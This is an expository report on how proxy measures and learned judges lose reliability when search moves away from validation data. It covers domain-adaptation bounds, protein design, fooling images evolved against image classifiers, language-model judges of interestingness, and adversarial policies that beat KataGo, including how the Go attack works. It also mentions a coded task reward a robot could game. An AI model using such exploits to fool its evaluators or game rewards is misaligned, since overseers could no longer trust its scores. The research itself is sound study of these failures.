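The two criteria can disagree more sharply. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that exp(KL) never exceeds ρ, but ρ can exceed exp(KL) by any amount. If a search keeps the same centre as the validation cases and its standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.41, ρ is infinite, whereas exp(KL) is only about 1.2. In this example, a search that spreads out around its starting point weakens the old evidence much less than one that moves away.

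Real artifacts have many features, and if the features are independent, m² is the sum of their squared shifts. A shift of half a standard deviation in one feature would make the 10,000 checks equivalent to about 7,800, but the same shift in each of 40 features would make them equivalent to less than one.

Reweighting the validation data would not give even a rough answer here. When the weights add up to one, the weighted average can't be larger than the largest error in the sample. The highest x among 10,000 validation cases is about 3.85, where the squared error is about 2.2, so the estimate for m = 10 would be at most about 2.2, while the true figure is 106. The weighted correlation would also have the wrong sign. It would be positive, because U rises with x everywhere below 5. The only warning in the data would be the tiny effective sample size.

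### The domain-adaptation bound

Importance weighting uses only the old errors and the two distributions. Another approach is to ask how bad the proxy could be on the new distribution, given what people can measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for rules that give a yes-or-no answer, such as a filter that accepts or rejects each artifact. Leaving out a small allowance for sampling error, it is

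err_new(h) ≤ err_old(h) + ½ · d(old, new) + λ

Here h is the rule, and the errors are the fractions of artifacts it gets wrong on the old and the new distribution. (The paper calls the new distribution the "target domain", which has nothing to do with the target in this report's sense.)

Validation estimates err_old(h). The divergence d measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that matter to the class of rules from which h comes. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of the old artifacts and some fraction of the new ones, and d is twice the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs. If two rules disagree on 1% of the old artifacts and 61% of the new ones, d is at least 1.2, and the middle term adds at least 0.6 to the bound. This term can be estimated without measuring the target on any new artifact, because checking whether two rules disagree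 doesn't require knowing which is right.

The remaining term is

λ = the smallest value of err_old(h′) + err_new(h′) for any rule h′ in the class

If λ is small, at least one rule in the class works on both old and new artifacts, but if it is large, none does, and choosing among them more carefully won't help. We can't calculate λ from past data because part of it is the error on new artifacts, which nobody has yet compared with the target.

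In ordinary applications, people hope that d is small. Open-ended search tends to make it large because it favours artifacts that are easy to tell apart from earlier ones. If a pair of rules always agrees on the old artifacts and always disagrees on the new ones, d reaches its maximum of 2. The bound is then at least 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the approach to other measures of error, so it applies to numerical scores as well as yes-or-no rules.

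*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no method can, in general, do without λ by making better use of the new, unmeasured artifacts. Assuming covariate shift and similar distributions is not enough to guarantee success, and neither is assuming covariate shift and a rule that has low error on both distributions.

One of their examples, restated in terms of artifacts, places six old artifacts, all bad, and six new ones, all good, at alternating, evenly spaced points on a line. The available rules accept everything below some cutoff and reject the rest. A rule that correctly rejects all the old artifacts accepts at most one of the new ones, so it is wrong about at least five out of six. This is still covariate shift, since no point is both good and bad. Packing more points into the same line makes the two distributions arbitrarily similar,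 as measured by these rules. The problem is that λ is close to 1.

The paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* reaches a similar conclusion for covariate shift, where a guarantee would require prohibitively large samples without strong prior knowledge about the task.

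These theorems imply that any confidence in a proxy on new artifacts must come from something other than the old checks and the appearance of the new artifacts. They are worst-case results, and the example on the line is contrived, so they don't imply that old proxies usually fail.

### The protein-design dilemma

Protein engineers face this problem in their daily work. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order affects properties such as how well an enzyme speeds up a reaction. Engineers measure the property for some sequences in a laboratory and train a model to predict it for others. A simple design algorithm then starts from one sequence, uses the model to predict the result of every change to a single amino acid, keeps the change with the best prediction, and repeats. The model is the proxy, and the laboratory measurement is much closer to the target.

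Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) argue in *Is novelty predictable?* that an algorithm has to leave the region around the training data to find a property value that nobody has observed, but a learned model is least trustworthy there. Engineers who trust the model too far will probably end up with useless designs.

How serious this problem is depends on what the protein engineer wants. An engineer who needs a different sequence for a familiar enzyme, perhaps to avoid a patent, may not need any new property value. A slightly higher melting point requires only modest extrapolation. An enzyme for a reaction that no known protein catalyses, which Fannjiang and Listgarten call radical novelty, is much harder to reach with a learned model.

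Design also introduces a complication called feedback covariate shift. In ordinary covariate shift, new cases come from a different distribution, but that distribution doesn't depend on the particular training data. In design, the training data determine the model, which helps determine which sequences come next, so different measurements would have led to different designs. Engineers therefore can't calculate the importance weights before training, because the distribution they need doesn't exist yet.

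Once the distribution of designed sequences exists, designers can generate as many samples from it as they like on a computer, which most people who deal with distribution shift can't do. These samples help them estimate the ratio between this distribution and the training distribution. But the estimate becomes less stable as the distributions move apart, and a model trained on reweighted data learns from a smaller effective sample.

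Another response is to estimate the model's uncertainty. Bayesian methods start from beliefs about how sequence might relate to property and update them with the data. Their uncertainty naturally grows away from the training data, but it isn't guaranteed to be right. Conformal prediction instead uses past errors to build a set of plausible values that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a version that keeps this guarantee under feedback covariate shift. But the guarantee holds on average over many draws of training data and designs, not for any particular protein. The sets also get wider as the designs move away from the data. If a set includes values for both an excellent enzyme and a useless one, it doesn't help much in deciding whether to make the protein, even if it contains the true value.

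Engineers can also choose to keep the search close to familiar states. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, tested this on a simulated robot arm. Their planner chose the arm's actions with a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will see after each action. They trained a second network to reconstruct familiar states and used its error on each predicted state as a penalty, so that the planner avoided sequences of actions that led to unfamiliar ones.

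The penalty improved results on all three of their tasks. For example, the distance between a cloth's final and desired arrangements fell from 9.2 to 5.4. The gains may be smaller than they look, because each result averages only five scenes and uses the penalty weight that worked best for that task. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states, so it suits cloth folding better than searching for a new kind of enzyme.

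### Lost warrant and failure

A proxy validated on old data may still be right on new artifacts. Suppose the designer in the illustration notices the slight bend in the 10,000 checks and replaces V = x with V = x − 0.1x², which fits every case exactly. At x = 10, the new proxy will be right if the same curve continues, but may be badly wrong if another process takes over, as in the earlier wind example. The old data provide the same warrant for the proxy in both cases.

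We need target values for the new artifacts to show that a proxy has failed, but we can show that it has lost its warrant just by showing that the existing evidence does not cover those artifacts. A failed proxy needs replacing, whereas one that has only lost its warrant needs checking and may turn out to be fine, even on artifacts that a frozen predictor could not have predicted.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, give an example of a model that kept nearly all its accuracy when the data changed. They trained a neural network to recognize breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small images of tissue from one Dutch hospital. The network scored a cancerous image higher than a healthy one 98% of the time on new slides from the same hospital, and 94% of the time on slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.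 People could know the drop was small only because pathologists had also labelled the second hospital's slides.

They also measured how far each image from the second hospital lay from its ten nearest training images in the network's internal representation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. About one in ten correctly classified images had a distance of 0.21 or more. Distance from the training data was therefore a useful warning sign, but it wasn't enough to determine whether a particular answer was wrong. The distances also covered a narrow range, and the second hospital's images showed the same disease, so the experiment provides little evidence about artifacts of a new kind.

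### What can carry a proxy further

The best reason to trust a proxy beyond the data it was validated on is knowing why it works. Fannjiang and Listgarten note that distribution shift stops causing problems to the extent that a model captures the true causal mechanism. Nobody knows the complete mechanism behind protein properties, but physics-based models capture some of it. Because these models are mostly not fitted to protein data, they should be about equally accurate everywhere, even if learned models are more accurate near the training data.

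Pizzochero and Ratti make a similar point about general relativity. Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight relied on principles not derived by fitting data, such as the equivalence principle, whereas a typical machine-learning model has only very general constraints apart from its data. Extrapolating from a mechanism requires assuming that it still governs the new cases and that no other process has become important.

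An invariance is a more limited kind of knowledge because it only identifies changes that don't affect the target. Rotating a molecule does not change what it is, so a model built to respect rotation needs no separate checks on rotated molecules, but it still needs checks on new sequences. Other regularities hold only approximately. In many proteins, for example, the effects of single amino acids matter more than interactions between them, but the extent varies with the property. Fannjiang and Listgarten recommend building such regularities into a model as preferences instead of strict rules.

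Researchers also try to learn invariances from data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* discusses methods that look for predictive features with similar distributions in the old and new cases. These methods can help where importance weighting is impossible, but they assume that the features still relate to the target in the same way. This assumption could fail if the simulator was wrong only about tall robots and the learned features left out height, because tall and short robots might then look alike.

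A verifier does not rely on new candidates resembling past data. A proof checker, for example, applies the same rules to each step of a proof, however unfamiliar the theorem. If it is correct for every possible input, a shift in the search distribution cannot make it less accurate. Its user still has to assume that the checker has no errors and that the statement it checks is the one that matters. The checker will accept a valid proof of a pointless theorem, so validity is only a proxy if the designer wanted interesting mathematics.

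When none of these is available, the designer may be able to rely on smoothness. If the proxy's error changes by at most L per unit of distance, its error on a new artifact is at most the error on the nearest checked artifact plus L times the distance between them. But L is hard to know outside the range of the checks. In the illustration with V = x, the error changes by at most 0.6 per unit between x = −3 and x = 3. Assuming that this limit holds everywhere gives a maximum error of 0.9 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.1 at x = 10, but the real error there is 10.

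Small steps make the assumption less demanding. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest retraining the model after each move of the search, so that it becomes more accurate on the sequences being considered at that stage. Measuring the target again at each stage as well (a later section covers how) takes far fewer cases than reweighting the original data. With reweighting, the designer would need about 7 trillion cases from the original distribution to have the equivalent of 100 checks on a batch centred on x = 5. If the search instead moves half a standard deviation at a time, 128 fresh checks at each stage are equivalent to about 100 on the next batch, so ten stages require only 1,280. The designer has to assume that nothing important changes abruptly within a step, and that people can still measure the target on the latest artifacts.

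## Learned judges on artifacts far from their training data

When no program can check an artifact, designers often use a judge, a trained model that scores artifacts in place of a person. A judge learns from past examples, mostly made by people, but an open-ended search soon produces artifacts unlike those examples. Experiments with image classifiers, language models and models that read images have tested how reliable the scores remain on such artifacts.

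### Images that fooled a classifier

In an early case, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve images scored by a version of AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognize objects on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each image, the network divides 100% of its confidence among 1,000 classes, such as starfish or baseball. The archive had one cell per class, which kept the image with the highest confidence for that class. The researchers had hoped the images would look like the objects.

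The experiment encoded images in two ways. With the first, evolution changed individual pixels, which mostly produced something like television static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. With the second, evolution changed a small network, called a CPPN, that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. This kind of network tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. The median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, but people could not recognize most of the objects.

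For comparison, the network's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 ordinary photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the evolved images were at least as good as photographs.

The images usually contained some feature that distinguished the class. The evolved starfish had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball had red stitching on white. A few such features may be enough to tell photographs of starfish from photographs of other things, which is all the network had to do in training. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this is the root of the problem. A classifier of this kind divides all possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. Evolution can go deep into that region without coming near a photograph.

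Checking the evolved images with a second network helped only partly. A network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights chose the same class for 64.4% of the images, though both networks gave more than 99% confidence to the same class for only 6.1%. Evolution could also optimize against several networks at once. Using the average score of three networks with different designs, it produced images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes in 4,000 generations.

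The confidence scores had failed as a measure of resemblance, but the search that used them produced pictures that people valued for other reasons. The researchers submitted some to a juried exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted about a third of entries. The jury accepted the images and gave them an award.

### Fifteen networks for digits, two for photographs

To try to make a network harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues took the CPPN images that had fooled it, added them to the dataset as a new class called "fooling images", and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved images against the new network.

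They did this repeatedly with LeNet, a smaller network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The first network was trained on 60,000 digits and no fooling images. The next had 6,000 fooling images in its training set, and each later one had 1,000 more.

| Network | Fooling images in training | Error on ordinary digits (%) | Median confidence in newly evolved images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
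| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 99.99 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.87 | 97.42 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 0.87 | 99.83 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.83 | 72.52 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 0.96 | 97.55 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 99.68 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.98 | 76.13 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 1.01 | 99.96 |
| 9 | 13,000 | 0.86 | 99.51 |
| 10 | 14,000 | 0.94 | 99.48 |
| 11 | 15,000 | 0.93 | 98.62 |
| 12 | 16,000 | 0.98 | 99.97 |
| 13 | 17,000 | 0.90 | 99.93 |
| 14 | 18,000 | 0.96 | 99.15 |
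| 15 | 19,000 | 0.95 | 99.15 |

Networks 4 and 7 were somewhat harder to fool, but each time the gain disappeared in the next round. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that scored above 99%. The error on ordinary digits stayed near 1% throughout, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

By contrast, after the researchers retrained the ImageNet network once, the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new class contained 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class. Without this extra weight on fooling images, retraining did not prevent fooling.

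The retrained ImageNet network appears to have learned to spot the style of CPPN images in general, including good ones. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognizable images from Picbreeder, a website where people had bred CPPN images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. A network that recognizes the style is hard to fool with CPPN images, but it is also a poor judge of which ones are good. The researchers think the digit networks could not learn the style because CPPN images are harder to tell from digits than from photographs.

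### Why researchers turned to foundation models

A classifier with 1,000 fixed classes is of little use for generating training tasks, which requires judging whether a new task is worth an agent's time. Measures of learnability cover only part of that judgment. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent could spend forever learning to lay out silverware in slightly different ways. Each layout would be new and neither too easy nor too hard, but people would not find the hundredth one interesting.

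Researchers had tried to write formulas for how interesting something is, based on novelty or curiosity for example, but programs tended to satisfy them with trivial variations. Many of these formulas also produce a result too late to be useful. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that measures such as learning progress can be calculated only after training, whereas a generator has to choose before it.

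A foundation model can judge what is interesting before any training starts. Zhang and colleagues rely on what it has learned from people's writing about what they find interesting or boring, and call a foundation model used this way a model of interestingness.

### OMNI

OMNI trains one agent on many tasks and keeps adjusting how often each task comes up. It tests the agent at intervals and computes the learning progress on each task, roughly the difference between the agent's recent success rate and a slower-moving average of it. It gives more weight to tasks on which performance is changing, in either direction. OMNI then prompts a language model with a description of the environment and a list of what the agent already does well, and has it label each of the other tasks interesting or boring. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and draws the next tasks according to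 the final weights.

Suppose ten tasks show equal learning progress and the model labels nine of them boring. The tenth task's share of training rises from 10% to about 99%. If the model instead wrongly labels just one of ten good tasks boring, that task will come up about once in 9,000 draws until the label changes.

The main test was in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. The researchers treated 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that always counted as failures. They ran each method ten times for 100 million steps, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. When tasks were chosen at random, the agent typically learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 using learning progress alone and 14 using OMNI. OMNI's agent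 also learned more tasks overall, 82 against 55, although it rarely practised the boring ones.

The researchers also replaced the language model with an oracle they had built, and the results hardly changed. The model had therefore divided the tasks into interesting and boring almost exactly as they had. But the boring tasks in these experiments were repeats of the interesting ones, combinations of them, or the same tasks under other names. These kinds of boring task are easy to describe in advance, so we can't infer from the agreement how the model would judge a task unlike any the researchers had thought of.

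In a third environment, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%, compared with 2 with learning progress and randomly generated tasks. The random tasks could require up to ten conditions in sequence and were often too hard, while GPT-4 had information about what the agent could already do. The gap may therefore come mostly from difficulty and be little evidence about the effect of interest.

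Zhang and colleagues write that if someone trained a generator to produce tasks that their judge model rates as interesting, the judge might eventually stop being a good indicator of interest. They cite Goodhart's law as the reason.

### OMNI-EPIC

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed environment. Its system writes the program for each new world, so in principle it can create any task that a computer can simulate, though the researchers limited it to one physics simulator and a small wheeled robot.

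The system starts with three task descriptions in an archive. It picks a task from the archive at random, retrieves the most similar ones, both solved and failed, and asks a language model for a new task that is learnable and interesting. A language model then turns the description into code for the world, the rewards and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.

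Next, a language model compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher checking the literature after having an idea. If the task passes, the system trains a robot on it, starting from the robot that solved the most similar earlier task. If the robot succeeds, the task goes into the archive. If it fails, the system modifies the task and tries again, up to a limited number of times. It archives tasks that still fail as failures so that later proposals can avoid them.

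In the training run the paper describes in most detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected only one task as uninteresting. A longer run of 200 iterations skipped training, on the assumption that robots could learn every task. Its tasks progressed from simple seed tasks to ones with moving platforms, levers and a robot football match.

One task from the long run is set on a construction site, where the robot must sort bricks, metal and planks into bins while avoiding vehicles. The description limits the robot to carrying one piece at a time, but the code doesn't enforce this. The bins are solid boxes, and the code counts a piece as placed once the robot has touched it and it touches the right bin. The task is interesting as described, but a robot would train on the coded version, where it could succeed by pushing every piece against the side of a bin.

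To measure progress, Faldor and colleagues extended ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new and eventually solved environments, by also requiring that a foundation model judge each task interesting. The count kept rising for as long as they had the resources to run the system, and it was higher than in a version without the models of interestingness. The comparison is partly circular because the full system used a foundation model to choose interesting tasks, and the measure then applied the same kind of test. The full system's task descriptions also spread more widely in a separate text model's embedding space, which supports the claim that the tasks were varied but not the claim that people would find them worthwhile.

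The paper includes a study in which 50 people judged whether the robot had completed the task, and their answers agreed with the system's in 72.7% of cases. This tests the code that detects success, not the judge that decides whether a task is interesting.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) offers a closer check on language models' taste, in this case in creative writing. Its evolutionary algorithm uses language models to write variations on existing texts, rate their quality and assess how they differ. The method filled more of the chosen space with high-scoring texts than methods without quality-diversity search did. People then rated some of the texts it produced, and the paper reports "reasonable agreement" between their ratings and the model's. Because this check uses the search's own output, it gives new evidence for trusting the model's ratings. However, it covers only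 the texts that people read, and a longer search might produce texts unlike them.

### Models in place of Picbreeder's users

Picbreeder offers a rare chance to compare a model's image choices with a large record of human choices. The surviving data contain 9,758 images that people published on the site between 2008 and about 2016, along with each image's ancestry. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* rebuilt the site and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Most of its experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

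In each session, the model sees 100 images from the shared archive, including the highest rated, the most recent and some chosen at random. It picks one to develop further or starts from random images. It then sees 15 images at a time, chooses one or more as parents of the next 15, and continues for 20 generations before it publishes one image with a title. Other copies of the model rate the published images from 1 to 5. The instructions call for images that resemble familiar objects. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, so the models looked at about 600,000 images per run. Each experiment had six repetitions from different random seeds.

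The study scored the archives in four ways. Semantic recall measures how closely the best image in the archive matches each of 1,824 nouns, using a model that places images and words in a common space. Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread in a similar space. To calculate this, the program picks 100 images that lie far apart and finds how large the spheres around them must be to contain the whole archive. Semantic coverage applies the same method to one-sentence captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tree balance is lower when a few images have most of the descendants.

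| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, with 25% of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, with full memory of the session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
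| Model, 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model, 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the standard setting, the model found recognizable objects almost as well as people did, but its archives were hardly more varied than those built by random choices. They filled with dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. When the researchers gave the model a memory of its last ten steps, several runs produced large numbers of nearly identical soda cans seen from above. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. Smaller models drifted towards fine-grained noise.

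People took larger steps between images than the model did. In one line of images, people went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The model reached a similar car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

Random selections made the archive more varied but its images less sharp. They did little to raise the tree balance, which stayed low because the model kept choosing the same few images to develop. Even when the model picked only the starting image for a session, it clearly chose some images more often than others.

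To imitate a crowd, the researchers then had a language model write 1,000 personality traits, such as a fondness for the look of bad television reception or a search for the visual equivalent of a siren, and gave each session one at random. With ten traits, the archive had split into separate regions. Sessions given a desire for the red of terracotta, for example, published a long series of almost identical red squares. With 1,000 traits, semantic coverage reached 0.734, within one standard error (0.013) of the human figure of 0.730.

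But between 10 and 20% of the images in these archives were noisy, mostly grey patterns that the researchers could not interpret. Such images were almost absent from the other settings.

### Why noise counted as variety

None of the main measures penalizes a bad image. Semantic recall uses only the best match for each noun, so hundreds of meaningless images do not lower it. The two coverage measures reward spread, which a meaningless image increases if it is far from the others. An archive of 2,000 images contained 200 to 400 noisy patterns, enough to occupy many of the 100 representative positions.

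The results don't support noise alone as the explanation for the scattered captions. A captioning model might write something arbitrary about any noisy image, but the random archive was full of noise too, and its semantic coverage was only 0.692. The patterns that raised the score were the ones that models had selected for 1,000 different tastes.

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the selections and wrote the captions. Suppose a session with the siren personality picks a grey pattern because the model associates it with a siren. The caption may then describe radiating waves of alarm. Another session picks a similar pattern as woven cloth, and the caption mentions cloth. The two captions are far apart, so the measure records two different ideas where a person sees the same grey noise twice. If this happens, the judge and the measure share an error, and agreement between them provides no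 independent evidence.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* compares the patterns to the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues but does not settle the mechanism. Each pattern might correspond to one preference, or many sessions might have shaped it until it satisfied several preferences at once. The paper proposes captioning the same image repeatedly, since widely varying captions would make the second explanation more likely.

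An additional measure did fall as the number of personalities grew, which was a warning sign. It averages how well each image matches its closest noun, so bad images lower it. But a single good image copied 2,000 times would score very well on it, and the paper attributes the fall to the archive having fewer near-duplicates. A designer who saw only the numbers could not have told whether the archive had become more varied or filled with noise, and the researchers found out by looking at the images.

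### Judging theorems

Language-model judges do much better in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), which tests whether a judge can identify the theorems that mathematicians single out. The theorems come from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for the proof assistant Lean. Contributors had singled out theorems by marking them as the main results of a file, including them in lists such as a well-known one of 100 theorems, or giving them names.

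The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model that rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, without seeing the theorem's name. The baseline was a weighted sum of simple features, such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof and the number of layers of earlier results below the theorem. Gangloff fitted the weights to the mathematicians' choices and tested them on files left out of the fitting. Each score below is the chance that a theorem people singled out ranks above one from the same subfield that they didn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

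| Method | Main results | Lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of earlier results alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All simple features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown the statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the judge also saw the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on the lists. Gangloff attributes its lead on the lists to the judge's knowledge of which results people teach and survey. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve on the features alone, which is encouraging for a search that has to decide before any later proofs exist.

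The features carried over to other formal libraries, with exceptions. Using only the five features that the libraries share, weights fitted on Mathlib scored 0.769 at predicting which Metamath theorems were on the list of 100, against 0.778 for weights fitted on Metamath itself. In HOL Light, the Mathlib weights predicted the theorems named after a person better than weights fitted on HOL Light did. But for theorems with other names, such as the commutative law, the Mathlib weights scored 0.416 in Metamath, worse than guessing. In 20,144 ordinary papers, where proofs leave many steps and sources implicit, features of the statement scored only 0.529 at picking out the results that authors had put in their introductions, while the judge scored 0.669.

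Gangloff also tested the methods on later choices. Features fitted to the lists from one date ranked the theorems that people added over the next two and a half years at about the 88th percentile, and the judge did better. Predicting which results later papers would cite was harder, with scores of 0.591 for the judge, 0.569 for the features and 0.625 for the authors' own emphasis. To rule out memorization, Gangloff used 1,418 papers posted after the release of the language models involved. Both methods did slightly better on these than on the older papers.

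People wrote these theorems and had already decided that each one was worth formalizing or publishing. The later papers came from the same community, with much the same habits. The judge only ranked finished work, and nobody generated new theorems from the ones it ranked highly. In the image experiments, by contrast, selection pushed the artifacts towards whatever the model scored highly. The theorem results are therefore good evidence for using a judge to sort human mathematics, but weak evidence for using one to guide a machine's exploration.

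One of Gangloff's experiments comes closer to that use. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote dull variants, for example by weakening the conclusion or treating only a special case. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the human theorem first in 45% of groups, against 26% for guessing. Ranking by the features put it first in 62%, but mostly because they included how well a statement fitted the preceding text in the file, which people had written to lead up to the real theorem. Without that information, the figure was 33%, against 21% for guessing. The features also did hardly better than chance on a type of variant absent from the fitting data. The fitting had captured how the language model constructs its variants, much as the retrained ImageNet network had learned the style of CPPN images.

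Definitions were harder still to judge, even though people had written them. At picking out the main definitions in Mathlib's files, the judge scored 0.549, the features scored 0.609, and later use of the definition scored 0.677. This resembles the verifier gap that Cao and Yang describe, since a definition introduces a new concept. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by what it later manages to do with them.

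## Blind spots of agents trained by self-play

The rules of a board game determine who won, so a program that plays one does not need a learned judge. Self-play relies on this to train a program without human examples. The program plays copies or past versions of itself, learns from the results, and repeats. AlphaGo, which Hughes and colleagues use as an example of open-endedness, improved through self-play. Each result is correct, but the results measure only how well the program plays against copies and past versions of itself.

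### Ratings within a family

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, uses a neural network that predicts likely next moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. KataGo trains by playing itself, and the network learns to imitate the moves the search chose and to predict who won. The improved network then plays the next games.

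Most positions in KataGo's self-play games arise from its own moves, so the search distribution shifts whenever its play changes. For example, an opening may become common because it wins, then disappear once later versions can answer it.

The usual measure of progress is a rating computed from games between versions of the agent. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their games, or about 64% for a 100-point lead. The rating is a proxy for strength against any opponent.

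Elo gives each player a single number, so it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. The KataGo project warns on its website that its ratings may be "mildly inflated" because its networks play only one another, and says that its rating games use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. Variety helps if the networks have different weaknesses, but games between them can't reveal a weakness that they all share and none of them exploits.

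Researchers had reason to expect self-play to remove such weaknesses. Idealized versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In 2020, Czarnecki and others argued that real games become less like rock-paper-scissors as players get stronger.

### An adversary for a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo. (This is Tony Wang, not the Wang who led the work on POET.) The program, called the adversary, learned by playing many games against one frozen KataGo network, the victim. It could query the victim's network about any position but could not read the network's weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and the victim's network to predict the replies.

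The adversary started with random weights, so at first it would have lost every game to the full-strength victim. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. Later they also increased the amount of search the victim used.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, an area containing stray enemy stones earns no points. KataGo passed while such stones were still in its territory, then the adversary passed and won. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

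Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness, which didn't depend on passing. The new adversary also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
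| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by 10 to 12 points either way. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at ten million it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. So more search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

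Wang and colleagues describe related work in which Timbers and others attacked a copy of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

### How the attack works

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

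The adversary beats KataGo but plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the adversary, KataGo and the amateurs form a loop like rock-paper-scissors. No set of Elo ratings can describe this loop. A 97% win rate would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it below players whom KataGo easily beats.

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against it compared with perfect play on both sides. If two perfect players take black equally often, each wins half the games. An adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points. We can't compute the exact figure because nobody can find the best possible opponent in a game with about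 10¹⁷² positions.

Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and because it loses to amateurs, it should win almost no games against superhuman programs.

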